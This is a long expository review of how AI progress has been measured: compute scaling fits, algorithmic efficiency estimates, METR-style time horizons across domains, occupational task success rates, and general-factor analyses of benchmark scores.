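*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared gains from better algorithms with gains from faster hardware in SAT problems (a type of logic puzzle), board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. For chess, Grace estimated how many Elo points programs gained from each doubling of hardware speed and attributed the rest of their improvement to software. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades, roughly half from faster hardware.

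In the areas where the two could be compared, gains from better algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Rates of improvement varied widely. SAT solvers improved by 5–15% a year, while some planning programs doubled in speed every year. Grace warned that these figures were probably optimistic, because fast-improving problems attract attention and easily measured qualities may improve faster than others.

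For machine learning, the survey mostly lists scores without separating the causes of improvement. One of its sources extrapolated a straight-line relationship between word error rate and the logarithm of training hours, and predicted that perfect transcription of broadcast news would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours. OpenAI later trained its Whisper models on at least 680,000 hours of audio, though not all of it was in English, and Whisper Large v3 still gets about 2% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings.

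It is sometimes unclear whether to credit compute or better methods. In 2012, a convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with about 15% error, while other teams had about 25%. Grace quotes an email in which Yann LeCun, who had developed such networks decades earlier, called the method well established and credited a very efficient program for graphics processors. The program was a software improvement, but it let the team use far more compute. AI Impacts, a research group that summarises the survey, notes that the survey's findings stop in 2013 and that machine learning was generally thought to have progressed faster afterwards.

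In *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), Constantin concluded that returns to computing power differed between fields. Performance seemed to rise in proportion to compute in games. It rose more slowly in image recognition, where it was levelling off, and probably also in language tasks. Speech recognition improved sharply when deep neural networks arrived in 2011 and kept improving. She found no clear trend in BLEU scores for translation, although people rated Google's new neural system 60–87% better than its predecessor.

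Much of the contrast between games and images came from the scales used to plot them. In a later correction, Constantin used a logarithmic scale for error and found that the image results looked much like those for chess and Go. Most of her charts also plotted scores against years, so she had to infer the returns to compute. One exception was a chart for AlphaGo, the Go program that beat leading human players. It showed Elo rising roughly in a straight line, or more slowly, as hardware grew exponentially.

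### Fitting the published record

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020, updated in 2022), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues tried to measure the relation directly. They collected 1,527 papers in nine fields: image classification, object detection, face detection, image generation, pose estimation, question answering, named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text), translation and speech recognition. The papers gave scores for 785 models, but enough detail to estimate training compute for only about 190 of them.

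The researchers estimated compute in two ways. Where a paper described the network and its training, they multiplied the operations in one pass by the number of passes. Otherwise they multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, which is less precise because it depends on how efficiently the hardware ran. They then fitted a power law without a floor:

log(1/error) = α + β × log(compute)

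For example, a β of 0.082 means that ten times the compute cuts error by 17%. The table lists each fit and the compute needed to halve the error, calculated from the exponent.

| Task and test | Models | β | Compute to halve the error (95% range) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ImageNet, counted operations | 80 | 0.082 | 4,400× (1,600–18,000×) | 0.71 |
| Image classification, ImageNet, hardware | 104 | 0.093 | 1,800× (720–5,000×) | 0.70 |
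| Object detection, MS COCO | 20 | 0.062 | 66,000× (8,200–2.6 million×) | 0.81 |
| Question answering, SQuAD 1.1 | 12 | 0.096 | 1,400× (320–20,000×) | 0.87 |
| Named entities, CoNLL 2003 | 12 | 0.027 | 160 billion× (1.4 million× or more) | 0.43 |

The fitted relations exclude speech recognition and translation. The 90 speech papers gave usable compute figures for only seven models. Translation had 14 models with such figures on one language pair and 12 on another, and scores rose with compute, but the compute budgets were too similar to give a reliable slope. The search covered nine fields, but the fitted relations cover only four tasks, two with images and two with text. Apart from ImageNet, each relation rests on 12 to 20 models, and the ranges for images and question answering overlap. This is weak evidence that returns to compute differ between those fields.

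Enough models had been tested on ImageNet for Thompson and colleagues to add the year to the fit. The exponent for compute then dropped from 0.082 to 0.065, and three years of better methods lowered error as much as a tenfold increase in compute. With methods held fixed this way, halving the error takes about 46,000 times as much compute, rather than 4,400 times. As in the worked example, the simple fit's estimate for compute had included some of the gains from better methods.

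Some single designs appeared to improve faster per unit of compute than their field as a whole, even though the field's record also includes gains from better methods. When compute was measured as the operations needed to process an image, the NASNet family needed about 40 times as much to halve its error, while the field needed nearly 5,000 times as much. The researchers suspect that such families appear to improve quickly because their small versions perform poorly. A model that became useless after losing a single operation would have an extremely steep curve, but that would be no reason to expect a larger version to be extremely good. Extending NASNet's curve to the compute of one of the largest image models gave an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the lowest error actually achieved.

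Their explanation is plausible, but noisy compute estimates would also flatten a line fitted to the record. EfficientNet, a family of models close to the best at most sizes, improved at almost exactly the same rate as the field.

### The projections and what followed

Thompson and colleagues extended their power-law fits to lower error rates and calculated the costs at 2022 prices. They also tried an exponential formula, in which each equal drop in error multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. The first cost below comes from the power law and the second from the exponential formula.

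| Test | Error in 2022 | Target | Compute, power law | Cost, power law | Cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.0% | 5% | 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 billion | $100 trillion |
| MS COCO | 38.7% | 30% | 10²³ FLOP | $1 million | $100 million |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 9.4% | 2% | 10²⁹ FLOP | $1 trillion | $10³⁴ |
| CoNLL 2003 | 5.4% | 2% | 10³⁹ FLOP | $10²² | $10⁴³ |

The researchers judged that the two formulas fit past results about equally well, but reaching 1% error on ImageNet would take 10³³ FLOP under one and 10⁹² under the other. They did not expect anyone to use that much compute, and argued that progress would stall unless methods became much more efficient.

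The main problem on ImageNet turned out to be the target of 5% error. The formulas set no lower limit on error, but by Volkov's count the wrong labels in the test create one at about 8.6%. A model trained with more compute could reach 5% only by learning to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. The 98% target on SQuAD has a similar problem, because people match the reference answers exactly only 82% of the time. The 2022 systems already matched them more often than people did, so the target mostly measures agreement with the annotators' choice of words.

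The warning that compute would soon become too expensive has not proved very accurate so far. Training Apertus, an open Swiss language model from 2025, took about 70 times the 10²³ FLOP predicted by the power law for the best ImageNet result of 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the 567-fold increase projected for 5% error on ImageNet would take about four and a half years. Developers were willing to pay for much larger runs, but those runs trained language models, which the projections did not cover.

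The 567-fold figure also depends on methods continuing to improve alongside compute as they did before, because it comes from a fit that doesn't include the year as a variable. With the exponent from the fit that does include the year, going from 9% to 5% with unchanged methods would take roughly 9,000 times the compute.

### Compute needed for the same score

A more direct way to measure improvement in methods is to fix a score and measure how much compute each generation of methods needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They trained later networks to that accuracy and calculated the compute each needed by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed.

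By 2019, the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. GoogleNet, an earlier network, needed 11 times fewer passes but more than twice as many operations per pass, so it needed only 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet.

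The measured savings depend on details of training. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps often changed them by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate for a higher level of ImageNet accuracy and faster rates in Go, Dota 2 and translation, but thought it was unclear how well the trend extended to other tasks.

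Erdil and Besiroglu (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, 2022) fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results, with terms for compute, data and better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They divided the credit for past gains using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added.

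Suppose more compute alone would have raised accuracy by 4 points, a better method alone by 2, and both together by 10. Compute adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6. The method adds 2 or 6, so its share is 4. Dividing the gains this way, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 25–70% to methods, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data.

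Ho and colleagues applied a similar approach to hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. They attributed more of the gain to additional compute than to better methods. The intervals for images and language overlap almost completely, so these studies don't show that methods improve faster in one field than in the other.

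### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates treat better methods as a multiplier on compute, so a method twice as efficient is equivalent to doubling the budget. This works if the old and new curves are parallel, as Hestness and colleagues found for the designs they compared. If the new curve is steeper, the multiplier grows with the budget.

Suppose reducible loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.04 under an old method and 0.05 under a new one. If the two methods perform equally well at some starting budget, a test at that budget would find no benefit from the new one. When the old method uses 100,000 times that budget, the new one can match it with a tenth of the compute. When the old method uses 10 billion times that budget, the new one needs only a hundredth.

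Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences by training small language models with methods from different years. Their oldest baseline was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the transformer. They also compared a modern transformer with a version that lacked several improvements made since 2017.

Most individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the change from LSTM to transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so combining the results of separate studies can overstate progress. The two transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent. The LSTM's exponent was smaller, and the transformer's advantage over it grew with compute. Droppo and Elibol had earlier reported the same difference in speech models.

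Extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated gains since 2012 were:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with a transformer scaled as Kaplan's group recommended.
- 3.7-fold from dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann's group recommended. Kaplan's rule wastes more compute as budgets grow.
- 2.6-fold from the other improvements, whose benefit did not depend on scale.

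The product is about 3,400. Ho's group estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At budgets near 10¹⁵ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 76-fold gain, even after including outside estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time.

The large figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times larger. The first two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25%. But they acknowledge that little research exists on how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with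 compute is fairly good over the range they tested, but the factor of 352 is a rough estimate.

Other recent work recognises that the benefit of better methods may depend on scale, but does not settle the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models ability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute and assumes that better methods raise the whole line by the same amount. It notes that they might instead make the line steeper, but leaves testing this to future work. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), an economic model of automation, uses the single multiplier but warns that it ignores any dependence on scale. It adds that methods may improve faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at producing new ones.

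### Why the yearly rates differ

The table converts the main estimates to the same units. The rows for Thompson's and Gundlach's groups are calculated from their results.

| Estimate | Task | Compute for the same result halves every | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet | 11 months | 2.2× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet | 9 months (4–25) | 2.5× (1.4–8×) |
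| Ho and colleagues | Language | 8 months (5–14) | 2.8× (1.8–5.3×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing budgets | Language | 11 months | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small budgets | Language | 21 months | 1.5× |

The ImageNet estimates range from 9 to 16 months, partly because Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach one fixed, fairly low accuracy, while the other two groups fitted a curve to results at many levels. The last two rows cover the same years. The row for small budgets includes gains from better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, which the row for growing budgets excludes, yet it shows a smaller yearly gain because it compares methods at a much lower budget. If gains grow with scale, some of the apparently steady yearly progress in methods may come from larger budgets making a few old inventions more valuable.

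The choice of baseline can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer, because their advantage over it stays at a factor of 2.

Estimates from the historical record also depend on how well analysts separated the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Whitfill argues that efficient models also tended to use more compute, and that correcting for this might reduce the estimate by Ho's group about tenfold.

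Finally, studies differ in what they count as a method. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which they regard as an important contributor, and they cite a September 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast titled "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". They also left out training models to reason at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimate that this training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although each answer then takes much more compute to produce.

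## Whether fields improve at the same time and speed

The compute needed for a given result seems to have halved at similar rates in image recognition and language, though the margins of error are wide. Saying that the two fields improve together could mean that their scores rise over the same years, that their scores rise at about the same speed, or that both fields have their unusually good years at the same time.

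Here is an invented example in which the first two are true and the last is false:

| Year | Field A | Gain | Field B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 31 | 11 | 18 | 8 |
| 3 | 39 | 8 | 31 | 13 |
| 4 | 52 | 13 | 39 | 8 |
| 5 | 60 | 8 | 50 | 11 |

Scores in both fields rise every year, and the correlation between them is 0.99. Both fields gain 40 points in four years, so their average speed is the same. But the correlation between their yearly gains is −0.89, meaning that one field tended to gain more in years when the other gained less.

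The levels of almost any two rising series correlate, so yearly gains are more informative, but comparing them takes many years of data to be reliable. With only four pairs of gains, two unrelated fields would show a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.89 about one time in nine. Allowing for a delay can also change the result. If we compare each of B's gains with A's gain the year before, the correlation becomes +0.68, though three pairs are far too few to conclude anything.

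Deep neural networks brought sharp gains in speech recognition in 2011 and image recognition in 2012, but Google's translation service didn't adopt them until 2016. A table of yearly gains would show the jumps in different years, even though related techniques improved all three fields.

Whether two fields improve at the same speed also depends on the measure. If the failure rate falls from 80% to 40% in one field and from 10% to 5% in another, the first improved eight times as fast in percentage points, but both halved their failure rates.

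### A forecast of the correlation

*How correlated will progress be across subfields of AI* (2021), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, covered 2021 to 2025. Only 18 people took part, and their median forecast was a correlation of 0.16, with quartiles of 0.05 and 0.31.

The question's title doesn't specify which subfields count, how to measure their progress, or whether to correlate levels or gains, and a fuller definition is hard to find. The forecasters probably had gains in mind, since the correlation between levels would almost certainly have been much higher. The question closed on 1 January 2025, but Metaculus still listed it as unresolved in August 2025. The forecast therefore shows that a few people expected a weak link, but it provides little evidence about what happened.

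Even with a clear definition, a correlation this small would be hard to detect. By the usual 5% standard, it takes about 150 pairs of gains to distinguish a correlation of 0.16 from zero, and four years of monthly scores would provide only 48.

### Task length as a common scale

Researchers need a common scale to compare how fast different fields improve. One candidate is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

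In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this scale to nine existing benchmarks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, had earlier found that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

The method assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, according to this formula:

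ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. With β at 0.6, the average in METR's software tests, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers added an allowance for guessing.

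They ran almost no new experiments. If a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard problems, they chose the values of h and β that best matched those scores. If it had only an overall percentage, they assumed β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that percentage.

The assumed value of β can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark take people 10 minutes and the other half take 160. A score of 50% implies a horizon of 40 minutes whatever the value of β. But a score of 90% implies about 15 hours if β is 0.6 and about 5 hours if it is 1.5, both well beyond the longest problem in the test. METR found a similar problem on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, where assuming a β of 0.6 exaggerated the differences between strong models.

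Many of the human times are also estimates. For a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest that allows 180 minutes for 15 questions, the researchers assumed that the longest question needed five times as long as the shortest.

| Field | Source of scores | Horizon in early to mid 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | GPQA, MATH, mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | About 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
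| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving system | Not directly comparable | 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful value | – |

The comparison is fairly good evidence that horizons in several kinds of text-based reasoning were growing fast in 2025, though their growth rates differed considerably. A horizon that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold.

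Computer use had a much shorter horizon but a similar growth rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or nearly two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate of the delay. If both horizons kept doubling every four months, computer use would stay nearly two years behind, with a horizon 50 times shorter.

Some of the gap may have come from poor tools. OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. More accurate clicking could therefore raise the horizon suddenly, even if planning did not improve. That explanation might not apply to WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying structure.

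Self-driving improved much more slowly, taking about 20 months per doubling. But METR measured it differently, using the average time between failures. The data also come from one company's system, so they are weak evidence about self-driving as a whole.

These growth rates don't show whether the fields improve fastest in the same years. Each rate is an average over the period in which models progressed from a benchmark's shortest tasks to its longest, and that period differs between benchmarks. Even the dates of new records would be hard to interpret, because a newly released general model may set records in science, mathematics and programming on the same day.

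### Where length is a poor guide to difficulty

On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure is a weak measure of ability because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments.

METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect of video length. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is relevant to the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, but the margin of error included zero. METR therefore left video out of the main comparison.

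Speech recognition and translation would probably have the same problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated tracker, explains that 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. A developer can likewise split a ten-hour recording into short pieces, so it is hardly more difficult to transcribe than a one-minute clip, even though it takes a person much longer. Time horizons are therefore least useful in some of the fields with the longest records of progress.

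Benchmark selection may also make progress look more uniform than it is. Researchers tend to publish a benchmark when they expect progress on it soon, and tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. METR had very few fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields usually catch up or stall. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, were mostly missing.

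### Equal doublings, unequal gains

Even where longer tasks are harder, a doubling of the task length an AI system can handle may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relation from the data. They found that difficulty hardly changed for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, then rose again for longer ones.

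On these tasks, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system whose horizon grows from 4 to 15 minutes is barely more likely to succeed at tasks of any length. The new curves were better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, especially for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

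This affects comparisons between fields because their horizons are on different parts of the scale. If programming horizons were 50 to 200 minutes in 2025, a computer-use horizon 40 to 100 times shorter would be between half a minute and five minutes. If computer use has a similar flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, its horizon could grow quickly with little improvement in ability. Nobody knows whether it does, because Nguyen and Fithian studied only software tasks.

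They don't dispute that horizons on METR's tasks have grown exponentially. Their statistical model estimates each system's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore record software ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. For other fields, they recommend first checking that human time predicts difficulty and that the relation is equally steep across the whole scale. They suggest that human time may not be the best measure for robotics.

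### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from a research group at MIT, compared many more kinds of work by measuring success rates directly. It tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. GPT-5 wrote specific cases of each task, and five of the models answered each case. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

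The 60,845 ratings gave an overall success rate of 60%. The table shows seven of the 22 job families.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 920 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | 5,235 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 5,680 |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | 6,050 |
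| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 5,755 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | 2,725 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 600 |

Task length explains little of the gap between legal work and repair. Across all the data, doubling the length lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points. Legal tasks may be harder for models, but lawyers may also have stricter standards for work they would accept unedited. The ratings can't separate these explanations, because workers in each occupation rated only their own kind of work.

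The selection of tasks matters even more. The researchers first used GPT-4 to remove every task on which it estimated a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time, leaving 11,768 of 18,786. They then required that each case contain all the necessary information and need only a written answer, which they capped at 700 words. The result for installation and repair therefore covers written work such as a maintenance plan, and does not measure whether a machine could carry out the repair.

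Newer models did better by a similar amount at all task lengths. According to the fitted curves, models released in 2025 succeeded at 66% of one-hour tasks, compared with 58% for earlier models. For ten-hour tasks, the success rates were 60% and 51%. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide. They contrast it with a crashing wave, in which models go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length.

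Models with more than 100 billion parameters succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than smaller ones at ten-minute tasks, but only 6 points more often at 17-hour tasks. The models also differed in training data and methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

All but a few job families gained similar amounts from newer models. This is fairly good evidence that recent language models have improved broadly at written work, and at roughly the same speed in different occupations. It is much weaker evidence about fields such as speech recognition and robotics, because the same language models did all the tasks and every answer was text. Comparing older models with newer ones also can't show whether different job families improved fastest in the same months.

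### Why doubling times can mislead

Mertens and colleagues also calculated time horizons, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. For the best models from each period, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, time horizons doubled every 2.7 months. This doubling time is shorter than most of METR's estimates, largely because success depends only weakly on task length here, so a small rise in success corresponds to a large rise in length.

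In their fitted model, each year of progress raises the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.41, and each tenfold increase in task length lowers them by 0.31. A year of progress therefore offsets 0.41/0.31, or 1.33, tenfold increases in length. That multiplies the horizon by about 22 a year, which gives the doubling time of 2.7 months.

Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's software results with a similar formula and found that each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08. With that slope, the same yearly improvement would multiply the horizon by only 2.4, which means doubling every nine or ten months. Two fields can therefore gain the same number of percentage points on tasks of a given length and still have very different doubling times. If the success rate hardly depended on length, a trivial improvement would produce an extremely short doubling time.

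For this reason, the MIT group prefers to report changes in the success rate. By that measure, the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. The same caution applies to METR's doubling times, which also partly reflect how closely task length and difficulty are linked in each benchmark.

The MIT researchers considered whether inaccurate estimates of task length had weakened that link in their data. They added random errors to the lengths of tasks with METR's steeper slope and found that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to make the slope as shallow as theirs, which they consider implausible. A more likely explanation is that METR's tasks have definite right answers and depend on long chains of correct steps, while many ordinary work tasks have a range of acceptable answers.

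### Uneven ability

Researchers often call AI ability "jagged", meaning that models do much better at some tasks than at others that seem no harder to people. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Even with such different levels of ability, fields can improve at similar rates, as the results for computer use show.

The comparison between programming and computer use is now harder to update. METR last added a model to its tracker in May 2026 and warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When the strongest models succeed at most of a test's longest tasks, their measured progress depends on the few that remain. Fields with the fastest-growing horizons reach that point first, so they could appear to slow down only because their tests had become too easy.

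Differences within a field can be as large as those between fields. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 benchmarks for AI agents and found that the best models scored above 90% on 13 of them. A single growth rate for programming would hide the differences between its tasks. Models had nearly reached the maximum score on competitive programming and were improving quickly at fixing problems in existing projects, but they still did poorly at making programs run faster.

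Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on others, but this correlation across models doesn't show that scores rise in the same years. The main experiments used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have overtaken, so some of the remaining gaps may have narrowed.

Faulty tests can also make progress look uneven. Shi and colleagues had people check the hardest tasks, and roughly a third were rejected as broken. One software test required particular log messages that were not in its instructions, so a correct solution would fail. Like ImageNet's wrong labels, such tasks can hold scores down while models continue to improve.

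Whether AI agents outperform people can depend on the time limit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

AI still does far worse at physical work than at written work. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, cited by Margondai and colleagues. That figure can't be compared directly with the 69% success rate in the MIT study's installation and repair category, because the tasks and standards differ. But it shows why good results on the written part of a manual job are a poor guide to the rest of it.

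## Whether one general ability lies behind test scores

Shi and colleagues found a link between scores on different agent benchmarks. It may also be that a model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at coding. If most pairs of tests are linked in this way, a single number per model could replace most of its scores.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence, or *g*, to explain this. Researchers now apply the same statistical methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker. If one dimension accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests, they call it a general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that such a factor can summarise scores without any single ability causing them.

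### Turning many scores into a few numbers

The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). Here is how it works on invented scores for five models.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 | −2.5 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 60 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 70 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 80 | 2.5 | 0 |

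PCA first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the three results that varies most between models, called the first component. The weights are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 each for coding and science, so the first component is close to a plain average. It accounts for 90% of the variation in the table.

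The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation. In this example, it is the difference between coding and science, and it accounts for nearly all of the remaining 10%. Relative to their overall levels, Model C is better at coding, while Models B and D are better at science.

The first component's share depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If each pair among K tests has the same positive correlation r, the share is

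(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

With r at 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests, 62.5% for four and 55% for ten. The share can therefore be larger in a study with few tests than in one with many, even if the correlations are the same. When the correlations differ between pairs of tests, the share is at least what the formula gives for their average.

### One factor or three

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers used factor analysis, which resembles PCA but separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. Three factors described the scores better than one did. These were comprehension, prediction of text, and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the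 variation. The researchers acknowledged that the fit was poor, and they had only two more models than tasks.

This result is also consistent with a large general component. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.56 over 27 tasks means that the first principal component explains at least about 58% of the variation. The three factors also correlated with one another (r = 0.22 to 0.51). Whether to call this one broad ability or three overlapping ones is partly a choice of description. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (r = 0.44) and worse at predicting text (r = −0.50), a pattern that a single ability could not produce.

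Later studies with more models found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. The paper favours the term "achievement" over "intelligence" for this factor, because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than skill at unfamiliar problems.

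Ruan and colleagues ran PCA on the test scores of the 77 models they used for forecasting. The first component, a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together, the three components accounted for about 97%.

In a more recent analysis of 156 models and 10 benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single factor was enough to describe the scores and accounted for 75% of their variation. All ten benchmarks were closely related to this factor.

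Krakauer says a general factor usually explains 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores. The shares found for models are larger, but this doesn't mean that models' abilities are more general than people's, because most studies of models mix weak old systems with strong new ones. A study that gave the same tests to young children and adults would also find a larger general factor than a study of adults alone.

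### Epoch's correlations and its index

Epoch AI compares how benchmarks rank models using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, whatever the gaps between scores. This suits benchmarks on which the best models all score near the maximum. Epoch kept only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common. Its page gives the number of remaining benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.

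The median rank correlation over all pairs was 0.73. Epoch then sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and reported a median of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. (One passage on the page reverses these two figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on other kinds of tests almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The correlations for individual pairs are much less reliable than the medians. Two unrelated benchmarks with only five models in common would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

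Epoch gives this agreement as a reason for its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. The index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − d)))

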